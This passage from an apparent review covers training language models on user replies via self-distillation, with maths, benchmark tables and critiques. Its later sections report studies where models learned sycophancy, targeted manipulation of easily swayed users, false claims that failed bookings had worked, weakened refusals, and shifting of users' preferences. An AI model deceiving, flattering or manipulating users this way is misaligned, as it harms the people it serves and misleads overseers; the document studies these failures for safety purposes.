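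They also show that self-distillation can move a model further than necessary. In the digit example, reinforcement learning would leave "4" and "8" in their original ratio. A teacher that has seen a solution with the answer "8" may push the student towards "8" alone, raising the divergence from 0.92 to 2.30. A long solution can also shift the student's wording, formatting and choice of method. The target may therefore be far from the original model even though the answers are on-policy.

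The most affected abilities were often related to the new task but not very similar to it. After maths training with a fixed teacher, the model's score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, fell from 62.9% to 58.7%. Several less related abilities stayed the same or improved. Testing only the new skill and a few distant ones could therefore miss much of the damage.

| Method | Sequence | Earlier abilities at the end |
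|---|---|---|
| Document training, then distillation, Thinking Machines Lab | 1 round | Almost fully restored |
| SDFT, Shenfeld and colleagues | 3 tasks | Kept |
| SDPO, Wang and colleagues | 4 tasks | Partly lost, or collapsed |
| GRPO, Wang and colleagues | 4 tasks | Kept |
| Standard reinforcement learning, Luo and colleagues | 5 tasks | Severe forgetting |

The two results for reinforcement learning may differ because the tasks differed. Luo and colleagues deliberately chose recent tasks on which the starting models did poorly, and Chen and colleagues' simulation suggests that forgetting increases when the new target is far from the starting model. On-policy training may therefore protect old abilities less when a model has more to learn.

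Commercial systems have gone through more rounds, but their developers publish less about whether the models keep old abilities. Cursor's published A/B test of Composer covers how users responded to the agent but not whether it lost abilities. Meta's character model went through 15 versions and had lost some maths and coding ability by the seventh. According to Lambert and Timbers, NVIDIA ran two rounds of distillation for Nemotron 3 Ultra and refreshed the teachers between rounds.

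### Where new ability comes from

Distilling from an earlier version can restore an ability but doesn't supply a new one. Self-distillation without extra information can't either, because an identical teacher and student give every token a score of zero. Each round needs something from outside the current student:

| Source | What it can add | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | New facts | Training on them can damage existing behaviour |
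| Demonstrations | Skills, and sometimes facts | The model must understand the example |
| Rewards | Better strategies | The model must sometimes succeed already |
| Users | Corrections, preferences and local knowledge | Users can be wrong or reward the wrong thing |

Specialist teachers must also learn their skills through other training before a student can combine them. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) notes that each of Nemotron 3 Ultra's more than ten teachers had its own training process. Users could provide new information more continuously, and Kleine Buening and colleagues use self-distillation to train models on users' replies.

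A model can add one skill after another without its gains compounding, that is, without each round of training making the next more productive. Gains could compound in SDFT because models that make better use of examples also make better teachers. If training improved that ability, the model would learn more from the next demonstration. But the evidence for this idea comes from comparing models of different sizes, not successive versions of one model. To test for compounding, researchers would need to give early and late versions of a model equally difficult new material and see whether the later ones learned more.

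## Using the user's next message as the teacher

A user's reply such as "I said YES or NO only" contains a correction, but on-policy distillation needs a teacher that can score every token of an answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues make the model its own teacher by showing it the user's reply. Given the complaint, the model would probably have answered differently, and the difference shows which tokens of the original answer to encourage or discourage. The developer needs no reward model, stronger teacher or corrected answer.

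Their method is a version of self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) in which the teacher's extra information is the user's next message.

### Scoring an answer in hindsight

For each exchange, the method works as follows:

1. The model answers a prompt, and the training program records the probability it gave to each token.
2. The user sends another message.
3. The program adds this message to the original prompt, labels it as a future user message, and tells the model to use it as a guide.
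4. Given this longer prompt, the same model computes new probabilities for the tokens of its original answer, without writing a new one.
5. The program compares the old and new probability of each token and updates the model.

The probabilities from step 4 make up the hindsight policy. If x is the conversation so far, y_i is the i-th token of the answer and o is the user's next message, the credit for that token is

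$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i|x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi_\theta(y_i|x,y_{<i})}$$

Suppose the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.30, and gives it 0.06 when the complaint is in its context. The comma's credit is ln(0.06/0.30), or −1.61. Suppose also that the probability of opening with "YES" rises from 0.20 to 0.50, because the model is now less likely to begin with a full sentence. That token's credit is ln(0.50/0.20), or +0.92. The update then makes the model more likely to open with "YES" and less likely to follow it with a comma.

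Kleine Buening and colleagues plotted these credits for 24 example exchanges with Qwen3-8B. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, informal words such as "Hey" and "Just" got large negative credits. When a user changed the subject by asking "What is 27*4?", the credits were close to zero, so training on the exchange would barely have changed the model. In these examples, at least, the method needed no separate filter for irrelevant replies.

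In the email example, the program applies the correction to the original request, so the model learns to write more formal emails even when nobody has asked for formality. This is useful if the model serves only that user. In a shared model, it is a problem, like giving everyone a vegan recipe because one person asked for one.

Some replies are also hard to interpret because the hindsight prompt contains the reply but not the answer it refers to. The model scores each token using only the prompt and the part of the answer before that token. "I said YES or NO only." is clear on its own, but "the second example is wrong" gives the model little useful information until it reaches the second example.

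### Why the update is a form of on-policy distillation

The same update follows from treating the hindsight policy as a teacher and minimising the reverse KL divergence at every token:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot|x,y_{<i})\,\|\,\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot|x,o,y_{<i})\big]$$

The bar means the program treats the teacher as fixed during the update. Without this, the model could reduce the divergence by learning to ignore the user's reply.

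At one position, let the student give token v the probability p_v and the teacher give it q_v. The gradient of the divergence is

$$\nabla\sum_v p_v\log\frac{p_v}{q_v}=\sum_v p_v\,\nabla\log p_v\,\log\frac{p_v}{q_v}+\sum_v\nabla p_v$$

The last sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Training moves down the gradient, so the update uses the negative of the remaining sum, which is the average of ∇log p_v × log(q_v/p_v) over tokens sampled from the student. This is a policy-gradient update with the token's credit as its reward.

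For example, suppose that after "YES" the model can only add a comma or stop. The last column shows how each choice would change the log-odds of the comma, per unit of learning rate.

| Token after "YES" | Original probability | Probability in hindsight | Credit | Change in the comma's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.30 | 0.06 | −1.61 | −1.13 |
| Stop | 0.70 | 0.94 | +0.29 | −0.09 |

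The average change, weighted by the original probabilities, is −0.40, the same value that minimising the KL divergence at this position gives. Kleine Buening and colleagues use only the token in the answer because this is simpler, although it makes the updates noisier.

Their proof holds the user's reply fixed while the answer varies, but in real use the reply depends on the answer. If the model had stopped after "YES", the user would have had no reason to complain. The two updates are therefore equal on average for a given reply, but not necessarily when the reply varies with the answer.

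### Does it maximise what the user wants?

Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that the method maximises a hidden reward r, which represents how much the user values an answer. Under idealised assumptions, the average credit for a whole answer is

$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x,o)}{\pi_\theta(y|x)}\right]=r(x,y)-\log Z(x,y)$$

The first assumption is that users tend to choose replies with a high reward. It gives a reply o to an answer y the probability p(o|x) e^{r(x,y,o)}/Z(x,y), where p(o|x) is how likely the reply is before one knows the answer, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The second assumption is that the hindsight policy follows Bayes' rule, so π(y|x,o) is proportional to π(y|x) p(o|x,y). Combining the two and averaging over replies gives the result, where r(x,y) is the average of r(x,y,o).

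Log Z weakens this conclusion because it depends on the answer as well as the prompt. In DPO, the corresponding term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two answers. Suppose a good answer adds 5 to the reward of every possible reply. The user's choice of reply stays the same, log Z also rises by 5, and the answer's credit doesn't change. The credit can therefore fail to reflect the difference in quality that a developer cares about.

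Bayes' rule also doesn't explain well why the method is useful. It gives the probability of each answer given the user's reply. Suppose the model is equally likely to write "YES" and "YES, water is wet.", and that users complain after 10% of the short answers and 90% of the long ones. After a complaint, the probability that the answer was the long one rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Applying Bayes' rule exactly would therefore give the long answer a positive credit of 0.59, even though users usually complain about it. Averaged over all replies, both answers would get the same credit, 0.37.

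The method penalises the comma in practice because the model treats the complaint as an instruction rather than as evidence about which answer it gave. Kleine Buening and colleagues call their assumptions clearly idealised and present the result as an interpretation, so the case for the method rests mainly on experiments.

### Results from real conversations

The team trained four models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations with about 50,000 user follow-ups. They kept at most the last five messages before each answer. The table shows scores before and after training. Arena-Hard's hard prompts cover maths and coding, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

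| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |
| Olmo3-7B, before DPO | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
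| Qwen3-8B, unfiltered WildChat | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

Qwen3-8B improved on every test, while Qwen3-4B gained most on AlpacaEval but got worse at maths and coding. The Olmo models' scores mostly changed little. No margins of error are given, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise. The team chose the learning rate by trying four values on Qwen3-4B, which may have made that model's results look somewhat better than the others'.

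For the last row, the team used a random WildChat sample of the same size, without selecting conversations that contained feedback. The gains were smaller and the score on hard prompts fell slightly, which is a reasonable result for such messy data.

Still, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from what users wrote. The team compared the trained models with the originals and with models fine-tuned on the logged answers, but not with a model trained on replies from unrelated conversations. If such a model had improved as much, something other than the users' corrections would have to be the cause.

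### Adapting to one user at a time

The same method can personalise a model by updating its weights after each batch of a user's replies. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this on summaries written by Qwen3-4B, with Qwen3-8B playing a user who preferred concise, casual and beginner-friendly text. The simulated user preferred the trained model's summaries to the original's in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions, or about three updates, and in over 95% after 200 interactions. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its style.

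A second experiment used a wider range of prompts and the larger Qwen3-8B, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the user. It introduced three compatible preferences, such as a dislike of empty praise, one after another for 500 interactions each. The model learned the later preferences without losing the earlier ones.

The simulated users were much easier to learn from than real people because they were instructed to comment briefly and only on their assigned preferences. The same model played the user and judged the results, and as judge it was instructed to ignore factual accuracy. A high win rate therefore shows that the trained model adopted the requested style, but its answers could have become less accurate. In some cases, describing the user's preferences in the prompt worked about as well, which may be enough for people who can say what they want.

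In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, an independent team (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test with newer models, training Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models on simulated users' replies. Over the first 250 interactions, the trained models won an average of 84.5% to 89.0% of comparisons with the originals. In a flight-booking task, where the model had to infer preferences from users' choices, accuracy rose from about 41% to between 62% and 74%.

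Hwang and colleagues object that training on raw conversations leaves it unclear which preferences the model has learned. Their system writes down its guesses about the user, each with a confidence score from 1 to 5, and revises them as evidence accumulates. The student and teacher both see these notes, but only the teacher sees the user's next message. Training with the notes beat training on raw conversations in eight of nine comparisons, usually by a few points. A developer can also read and correct the notes, which is much harder to do with changes to a model's weights.

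Neither of the main experiments by Kleine Buening and colleagues tested on-policy learning from real users. The WildChat users were replying to older models, not to the one in training. In the personalisation tests, the model learned from replies to its own answers, but another language model wrote those replies. A full test would need real people, including some who are vague, inconsistent or wrong, to react to a model that keeps changing in response to them.

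### Turning replies into rewrites, scores and hints

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the language model uses the user's follow-up to rewrite its unsatisfactory answer, and DPO then trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original. The model also receives a short description of the user, which it writes from that user's earlier conversations. This method takes more compute than SDPO because the model has to write a new answer, but it lets the developer inspect the correction before training on it.

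Training improved results on real users' requests by 23.4 points when a reward model filtered out poor rewrites and low-quality prompts, but by only 2.5 points without this filtering. Users' follow-ups explain only part of the gain. On a test that compares answers with ChatGPT's originals, the win rate rose from 32.5% to 46.3% after training on answers rewritten without the follow-up, and to 52.0% after training on answers rewritten with it. Ten human participants preferred the final model to the original in 72.6% of comparisons.

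Answers and replies were mismatched in this experiment too. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues replaced its answers with new ones from Llama 3.1 8B but kept the users' messages, so a complaint may describe a fault that the Llama answer doesn't have. They also used fixed data, and say they expect larger gains from a deployed model that learns from its own conversations.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extracts two signals from each user reply. A judge model uses the reply to score the previous answer as good, bad or neutral. If the reply contains a usable correction, the judge also writes it out as a short hint. For example, "thanks, looks good" yields only a score, while "you should have checked the file first" yields both a score and a hint. Training combines GRPO on the scores with self-distillation on the hints.

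The system was tested on OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on a user's own computer. The simulated users had simple preferences: a student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The table shows how many sessions each method needed before its first response met the user's preference in three consecutive sessions.

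| Method | One model shared by all three | A separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, which stores notes for the model to read | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, which does the same | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Hints contain more information than scores, but scores are available far more often, which probably explains why learning from hints alone was so slow. When each user had a separate model, changing the weights was no faster than keeping notes. Sharing one model helped, but the three users gave it different tasks, so their preferences never conflicted. If two people wanted opposite styles for the same task, a shared model would need some way to tell them apart.

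Token credits can also be extreme. The researchers found very large gaps between the probabilities with and without a hint, and in these tests they limited each gap to between −1 and +1, which would change the comma's credit from −1.61 to −1. When a judge suggested several hints, they chose the one that left the teacher's most likely tokens closest to the student's. With a larger model, choosing a hint at random instead raised the average from about 12 sessions to 16.

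### Which feedback makes a good teacher

SDPO originally used feedback from programs rather than people. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems from LiveCodeBench. When an attempt failed, the teacher's prompt included the error message or failed test, along with a correct solution if the student had found one in another attempt. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, because their rewards are equal, but SDPO can still learn from the error messages. The model reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO, compared with 41.2% with GRPO and 27.9% before training.

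They also varied what the teacher saw:

| Extra information for the teacher | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Test output | 39.9% |
| A correct solution by the student | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 44.5% |

Including the failed attempt in the prompt made the teacher more likely to repeat it. This is one reason to leave the original answer out of the hindsight prompt, as Kleine Buening and colleagues do, even though some user replies are harder to understand without it.

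A complete, correct solution can also be a poor guide to what was wrong with a particular answer. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems. The teacher received a reference solution in one version and a larger model's critique in the other. The critique copied the student's correct steps and replaced the wrong ones.

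Average accuracy was 35.8% with the critique, 30.6% with the reference solution, and 19.7% with GRPO. The evidence is limited, because Kara and Ersoy tested on only 30 problems and reported each method's best result during training. But their plots of token credits explain the difference well. With the reference solution, even a fully correct answer got negative credits almost throughout, because the reference used different wording and steps. With the critique, negative credits were concentrated near the errors.

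The critique had to copy the correct steps. If it only marked a step as correct, that step's tokens still tended to get negative credits. Users seldom repeat the good parts of an answer when they complain about the rest. A short complaint about one fault may do little harm, but pasting in an alternative solution could make the model unlearn correct steps as well as faulty ones.

### Negative results for SDPO

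The gains on programming problems did not carry over to new problems. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* that the original experiment trained and tested on the same problems, holding back only some of the tests for each. They reproduced the method's advantage over GRPO under similar conditions, then split the problems into separate training and test sets. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after 200 updates.

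| Model | SDPO, training problems with new tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

Training with SDPO taught the model to solve the training problems but not to program better in general. In science, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the subject it was trained on about as much as GRPO did. But training with SDPO on any one of the four sciences lowered average accuracy on the other subjects by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO left it about the same.

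Adhinarta and colleagues also tested whether self-distillation moves a model in the direction that increases reward. On Qwen3 models, its updates matched that direction less closely than GRPO's did, and on new problems they often pointed away from it. This is further reason to doubt that the hidden-reward argument holds in practice, although the experiments used correct answers and test results instead of users' replies. The WildChat results avoid the flaw in the original coding experiment because the benchmarks were separate from the training conversations.

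In maths, one likely cause of failure is that the teacher has seen the solution, so its output shows no hesitation. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that SDPO suppresses words such as "wait" and "hmm", which reasoning models use when they stop to check their work. With the base version of Qwen3-8B, the score fell to zero within 20 updates. Users' corrections could have a related effect. If a user supplies a date that the model could only have guessed, the hindsight policy will state it confidently, and the student may learn to state its guesses at other dates just as confidently.

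Training can also become unstable, especially if the teacher is the latest version of the student, as in the algorithm for user replies. Hübotter and colleagues found that this kind of teacher reached at most 36.1% on LiveCodeBench before training broke down, compared with 49.3% for one whose weights followed the student's slowly. But even with a slowly updated teacher, the model in Wang and colleagues' four-task test ended up endlessly repeating the marker that frames a final answer in maths.

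### Friendly replies that weaken refusals

The most worrying result involves users who do nothing wrong. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) adapted the user-reply method to 20 harmful requests, all of which Qwen3-14B initially refused or answered safely. A simulated user responded positively and praised the refusals. The training program repeatedly updated the model on these replies, using each new version as the next teacher.

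This training weakened the model's refusals instead of strengthening them. On SORRY-Bench, a separate set of 440 unsafe requests, the model complied with 31% of requests before the training and up to 55% after it, or up to 64% when the teacher rather than the student wrote the training answers. Maths and instruction-following scores held steady in the related tests with fixed replies, so ordinary capability benchmarks would not have revealed the damage.

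The content of the reply seems to matter less than one would expect. Each of those tests used one fixed phrase for every reply. With "I like Owls", which has nothing to do with the request, compliance rose to 73% in on-policy training. With "Do not help with my request", compliance fell or stayed about the same.

The experiment is narrower than real deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained repeatedly on a few harmful prompts and reported results from the point in training where harmful compliance was highest. Randomly chosen harmless prompts didn't produce the effect, but harmless prompts that the researchers selected to produce it did. Mixing random harmless prompts with the harmful ones didn't protect against it.

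The owl result makes the earlier plots less reassuring. Irrelevant replies barely changed the credits there, but the plots show only single exchanges with a fixed model. When each updated model becomes the next teacher, small shifts can add up, even if no single reply looks dangerous.

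## When users approve of answers that harm them

The simulated users in those experiments praised refusals that deserved praise, and the harm came from how the training used their replies. A different problem arises when people sincerely approve of answers that are bad for them, because the training can then make the model worse even when it works as intended.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

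OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week, over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. OpenAI says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

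The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One was the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI said more cautiously that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy by weakening the main reward signal.

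Several changes can together make a model flatter users even if none would do so alone. Suppose the existing training favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 1 point, and each of three changes shifts the balance towards flattery by 0.4. The candid answer stays ahead by 0.6 after any one change and by 0.2 after any two, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.2. A developer who tested the changes one at a time would have seen the model give the candid answer every time.

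Neither account reports a test that removed the update's changes one at a time, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown. OpenAI also says memory, which lets ChatGPT use details about a person from earlier conversations, makes sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company has no evidence of a broad effect.

Before the release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

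OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests and give more weight to hands-on trials. It committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when A/B results are good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and comment on them directly. That would help only if someone asks them about more than whether they like the model, which the A/B test had already measured.

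### Models that learn whom to manipulate

Flattery is a fairly mild way to win approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn worse ones. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and updated it repeatedly with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad. Other language models played the users in four kinds of conversation:

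| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim that the booking had worked, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | Answers that followed a pleasant experience of trying it | To leave out the risks |
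| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Although the original model had mostly behaved well, the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

It is unrealistic to assume that everyone in a therapy-style chat would reward encouragement to take drugs. The team therefore repeated that experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to give harmful answers to those users and behave appropriately with the rest. The following made-up approval rates show why training favours this:

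| Policy | Ordinary users (98%) | Easily swayed users (2%) | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn everyone | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.790 |
| Encourage everyone | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.116 |
| Warn ordinary users, encourage the others | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.802 |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the model's ratings, but encouraging only targeted users raises the average slightly. In an A/B test, the targeting model would therefore look like a small improvement on the first model.

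To target certain users, a model needs some way to tell them apart. In the main experiment, the background information about the 2% implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result held without this hint, so other differences between users were enough. Paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. A deployed chatbot often has a lot of information about its user from the conversation, and more if it has a memory.

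One of the two main remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix standard safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. A developer who relied on those scores would have believed the problem was getting better.

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and filter out harmful ones before training. The team tried a general instruction, a list of written principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the rejected answers as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. In the therapy and political conversations, it removed much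 of the blatant harm, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline answers that passed the filter.

Ordinary tests missed most of this harmful behavior. Sycophancy and toxicity scores often didn't change after training, and they matched the original model's when only 2% of users rewarded harm. Reading the model's reasoning was no safeguard either, because when the researchers had a trained model write out its thinking before it replied, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

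These are older results from small models and simulated people. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but also in 2024. They concede that the simulated feedback isn't representative and call the advice conversations unrealistic. Their argument depends on only a small minority of real users rewarding harmful answers, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes newer experiments with people in the US, the UK and India, on public policy, finance and health. These experiments measure how often a model tries to manipulate people and whether it succeeds. Because they evaluate finished models, they can't show whether training on user feedback caused the behaviour.

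### How people rate advice that flatters them

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how real people react. The study first compared 11 models with people and reports that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. In one case described by The Decoder, someone asked whether it had been wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-rated human reply explained that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o said it wasn't wrong and praised the person's intention to clean up.

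The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the US. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of the model. One had instructions to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other had instructions to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable (Cheng et al., 2025 preprint).

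| After the live conversation | Agreeable version compared with the critical one |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher |
| Trust in the model's competence | 8% higher |
| Trust in its morals | 9% higher |
| Stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |

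The other two experiments asked people to imagine themselves in a dilemma where most Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had read a critical answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one. Making the answer warmer or more machine-like didn't significantly change its effect on participants' judgement, and neither did telling them that a human had written it. Removing only the gushing tone may therefore leave most of the problem in place.

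Participants were randomly assigned, so the difference between the two versions must have caused these effects. But there was no neutral version, so some of the gap may come from people disliking a model that condemned them. Some participants in the live conversations may also have been in the right, which would make the agreeable version more accurate in those cases. The researchers measured what people said they would do rather than what they later did, and they didn't train a model on the ratings. The results show that approval can favour agreement over criticism, but not how much more agreeable a model would become if trained on that approval.

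Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* examines 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Another Claude model checked them for exchanges that could leave people with false beliefs, with moral judgements that weren't their own, or with actions they might regret. The most common severe risk was false beliefs, typically because Claude agreed with something the user already suspected. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, which would be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations a day. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

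The team then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of risk. The pattern changed when there were signs that harm had actually happened:

| Sign of actual harm | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| The user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
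| The user had accepted a moral judgement that wasn't their own | Well below average |
| The user had acted against their own values | Well below average |

In the last two cases, users often expressed regret. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, then said the words didn't feel like their own. Users who had come to believe something false mostly didn't know it, so they had no reason to complain.

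This comparison doesn't show that the harmful content caused the approval. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a better answer. People who seek reassurance may also give more thumbs-up in general. The share of rated conversations with these risks rose during 2025, particularly after May, but the team couldn't tell whether the cause was new models, different users, or people confiding more in Claude.

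Annotators' preferences aren't a complete safeguard either. The team wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected among them with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The reward model didn't show the preference for such answers that users seem to have, but it didn't do much to filter them out.

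### When a system changes what users want

In the cases so far, the user's preferences stayed the same while the model learned to satisfy them. A system can also get better ratings by changing those preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this mathematically.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a family quarrel twice. At first they would rate a candid answer 6 and a flattering one 4. But if the chatbot flatters them the first time, they get used to it, and the second time they would rate flattery 10 and candour 1. Two candid answers earn 6 + 6 = 12, while two flattering ones earn 4 + 10 = 14. Training that maximises the total rating therefore favours flattery from the start, even though the user would originally have preferred candour both times.

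In this account, the system maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

where H is the number of steps, s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is what the system does, and R is the user's rating. The symbol θ_t stands for everything about the user at that moment that affects the rating, including their preferences, beliefs and mood. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats θ as constant. Once the system can change it, the developer has to decide which version of the user should judge each answer.

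| Whose preferences count | Two candid answers | Two flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| The user's at the time of each answer | 12 | 14 |
| The user's at the start | 12 | 8 |
| The user's at the end | 12 | 20 |

Judging by the user's starting preferences gives the better result here, but those preferences can also be the wrong standard. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose user begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that serves only those preferences would keep encouraging the patterns, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them. Final preferences may be wiser, since people often learn from experience, but judging everything by them gives the system the strongest incentive to persuade the user. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to this option, because annotators judge an answer only after reading it, when it may already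 have persuaded them.

Optimizing only for the next rating would work in the example, where a candid first answer scores 6 and a flattering one scores 4, but it doesn't work in general. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes people trust a website less tomorrow, so a system optimized only for today's clicks will choose it. A system that plans further ahead can learn to avoid clickbait, but it also has more time to benefit from changing people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple setting with one irreversible change of preferences, changing them is the best policy over a long enough period if the changed user gives higher average ratings in the long run.

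They compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences count. Each one either rewarded some undesirable influence or made the system too cautious to be useful. One of their own proposals allows influence only if the user would consider the outcome at least as good as having no system, under every set of preferences the user might develop. In the quarrel example, the flattered user and the original user disagree about almost everything, so few kinds of influence might pass this test. But a complete ban on influence would rule out good teaching and therapy, which are supposed to change people.

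These results describe what an ideal optimiser would do, and today's training methods are far from ideal. Williams and colleagues tried rewarding their models over conversations of up to ten steps, but training was so unstable that it produced no more harm than training over one or two steps. Most systems that learn from users score a single answer or edit, so they aren't trained to change users' tastes over time. Those tastes could still shift from one release to the next. If flattery makes people value it more, each new batch of ratings will favour it more strongly, and retraining the reward model on current users' ratings will strengthen the effect.

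There is some evidence for such a loop within single conversations. *PRISM-X* (2026), which compares human and simulated users, found that when people talk to a model, each side's sycophancy tends to increase the other's. Simulated users were highly sycophantic almost from the start, and when they became more sycophantic, the model became less so. Experiments with simulated users may therefore misrepresent these loops, especially in long conversations. None of these studies measured whether months of flattery change what people want from a chatbot.

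### What users notice that annotators miss

User feedback is still useful to developers. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback helped it recognise within days a fault that its evaluations had missed. Users also find out things that an annotator can't, such as when someone who asked for a train ticket learns at the station that it doesn't exist, or a programmer maintaining the code discovers that a fix broke something else.

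Some people dislike flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some ChatGPT users who noticed it began using the model only for practical tasks. A developer who looks only at ratings could easily misread this, because these users may no longer rate personal advice, which would leave more of the ratings to people who like being flattered.

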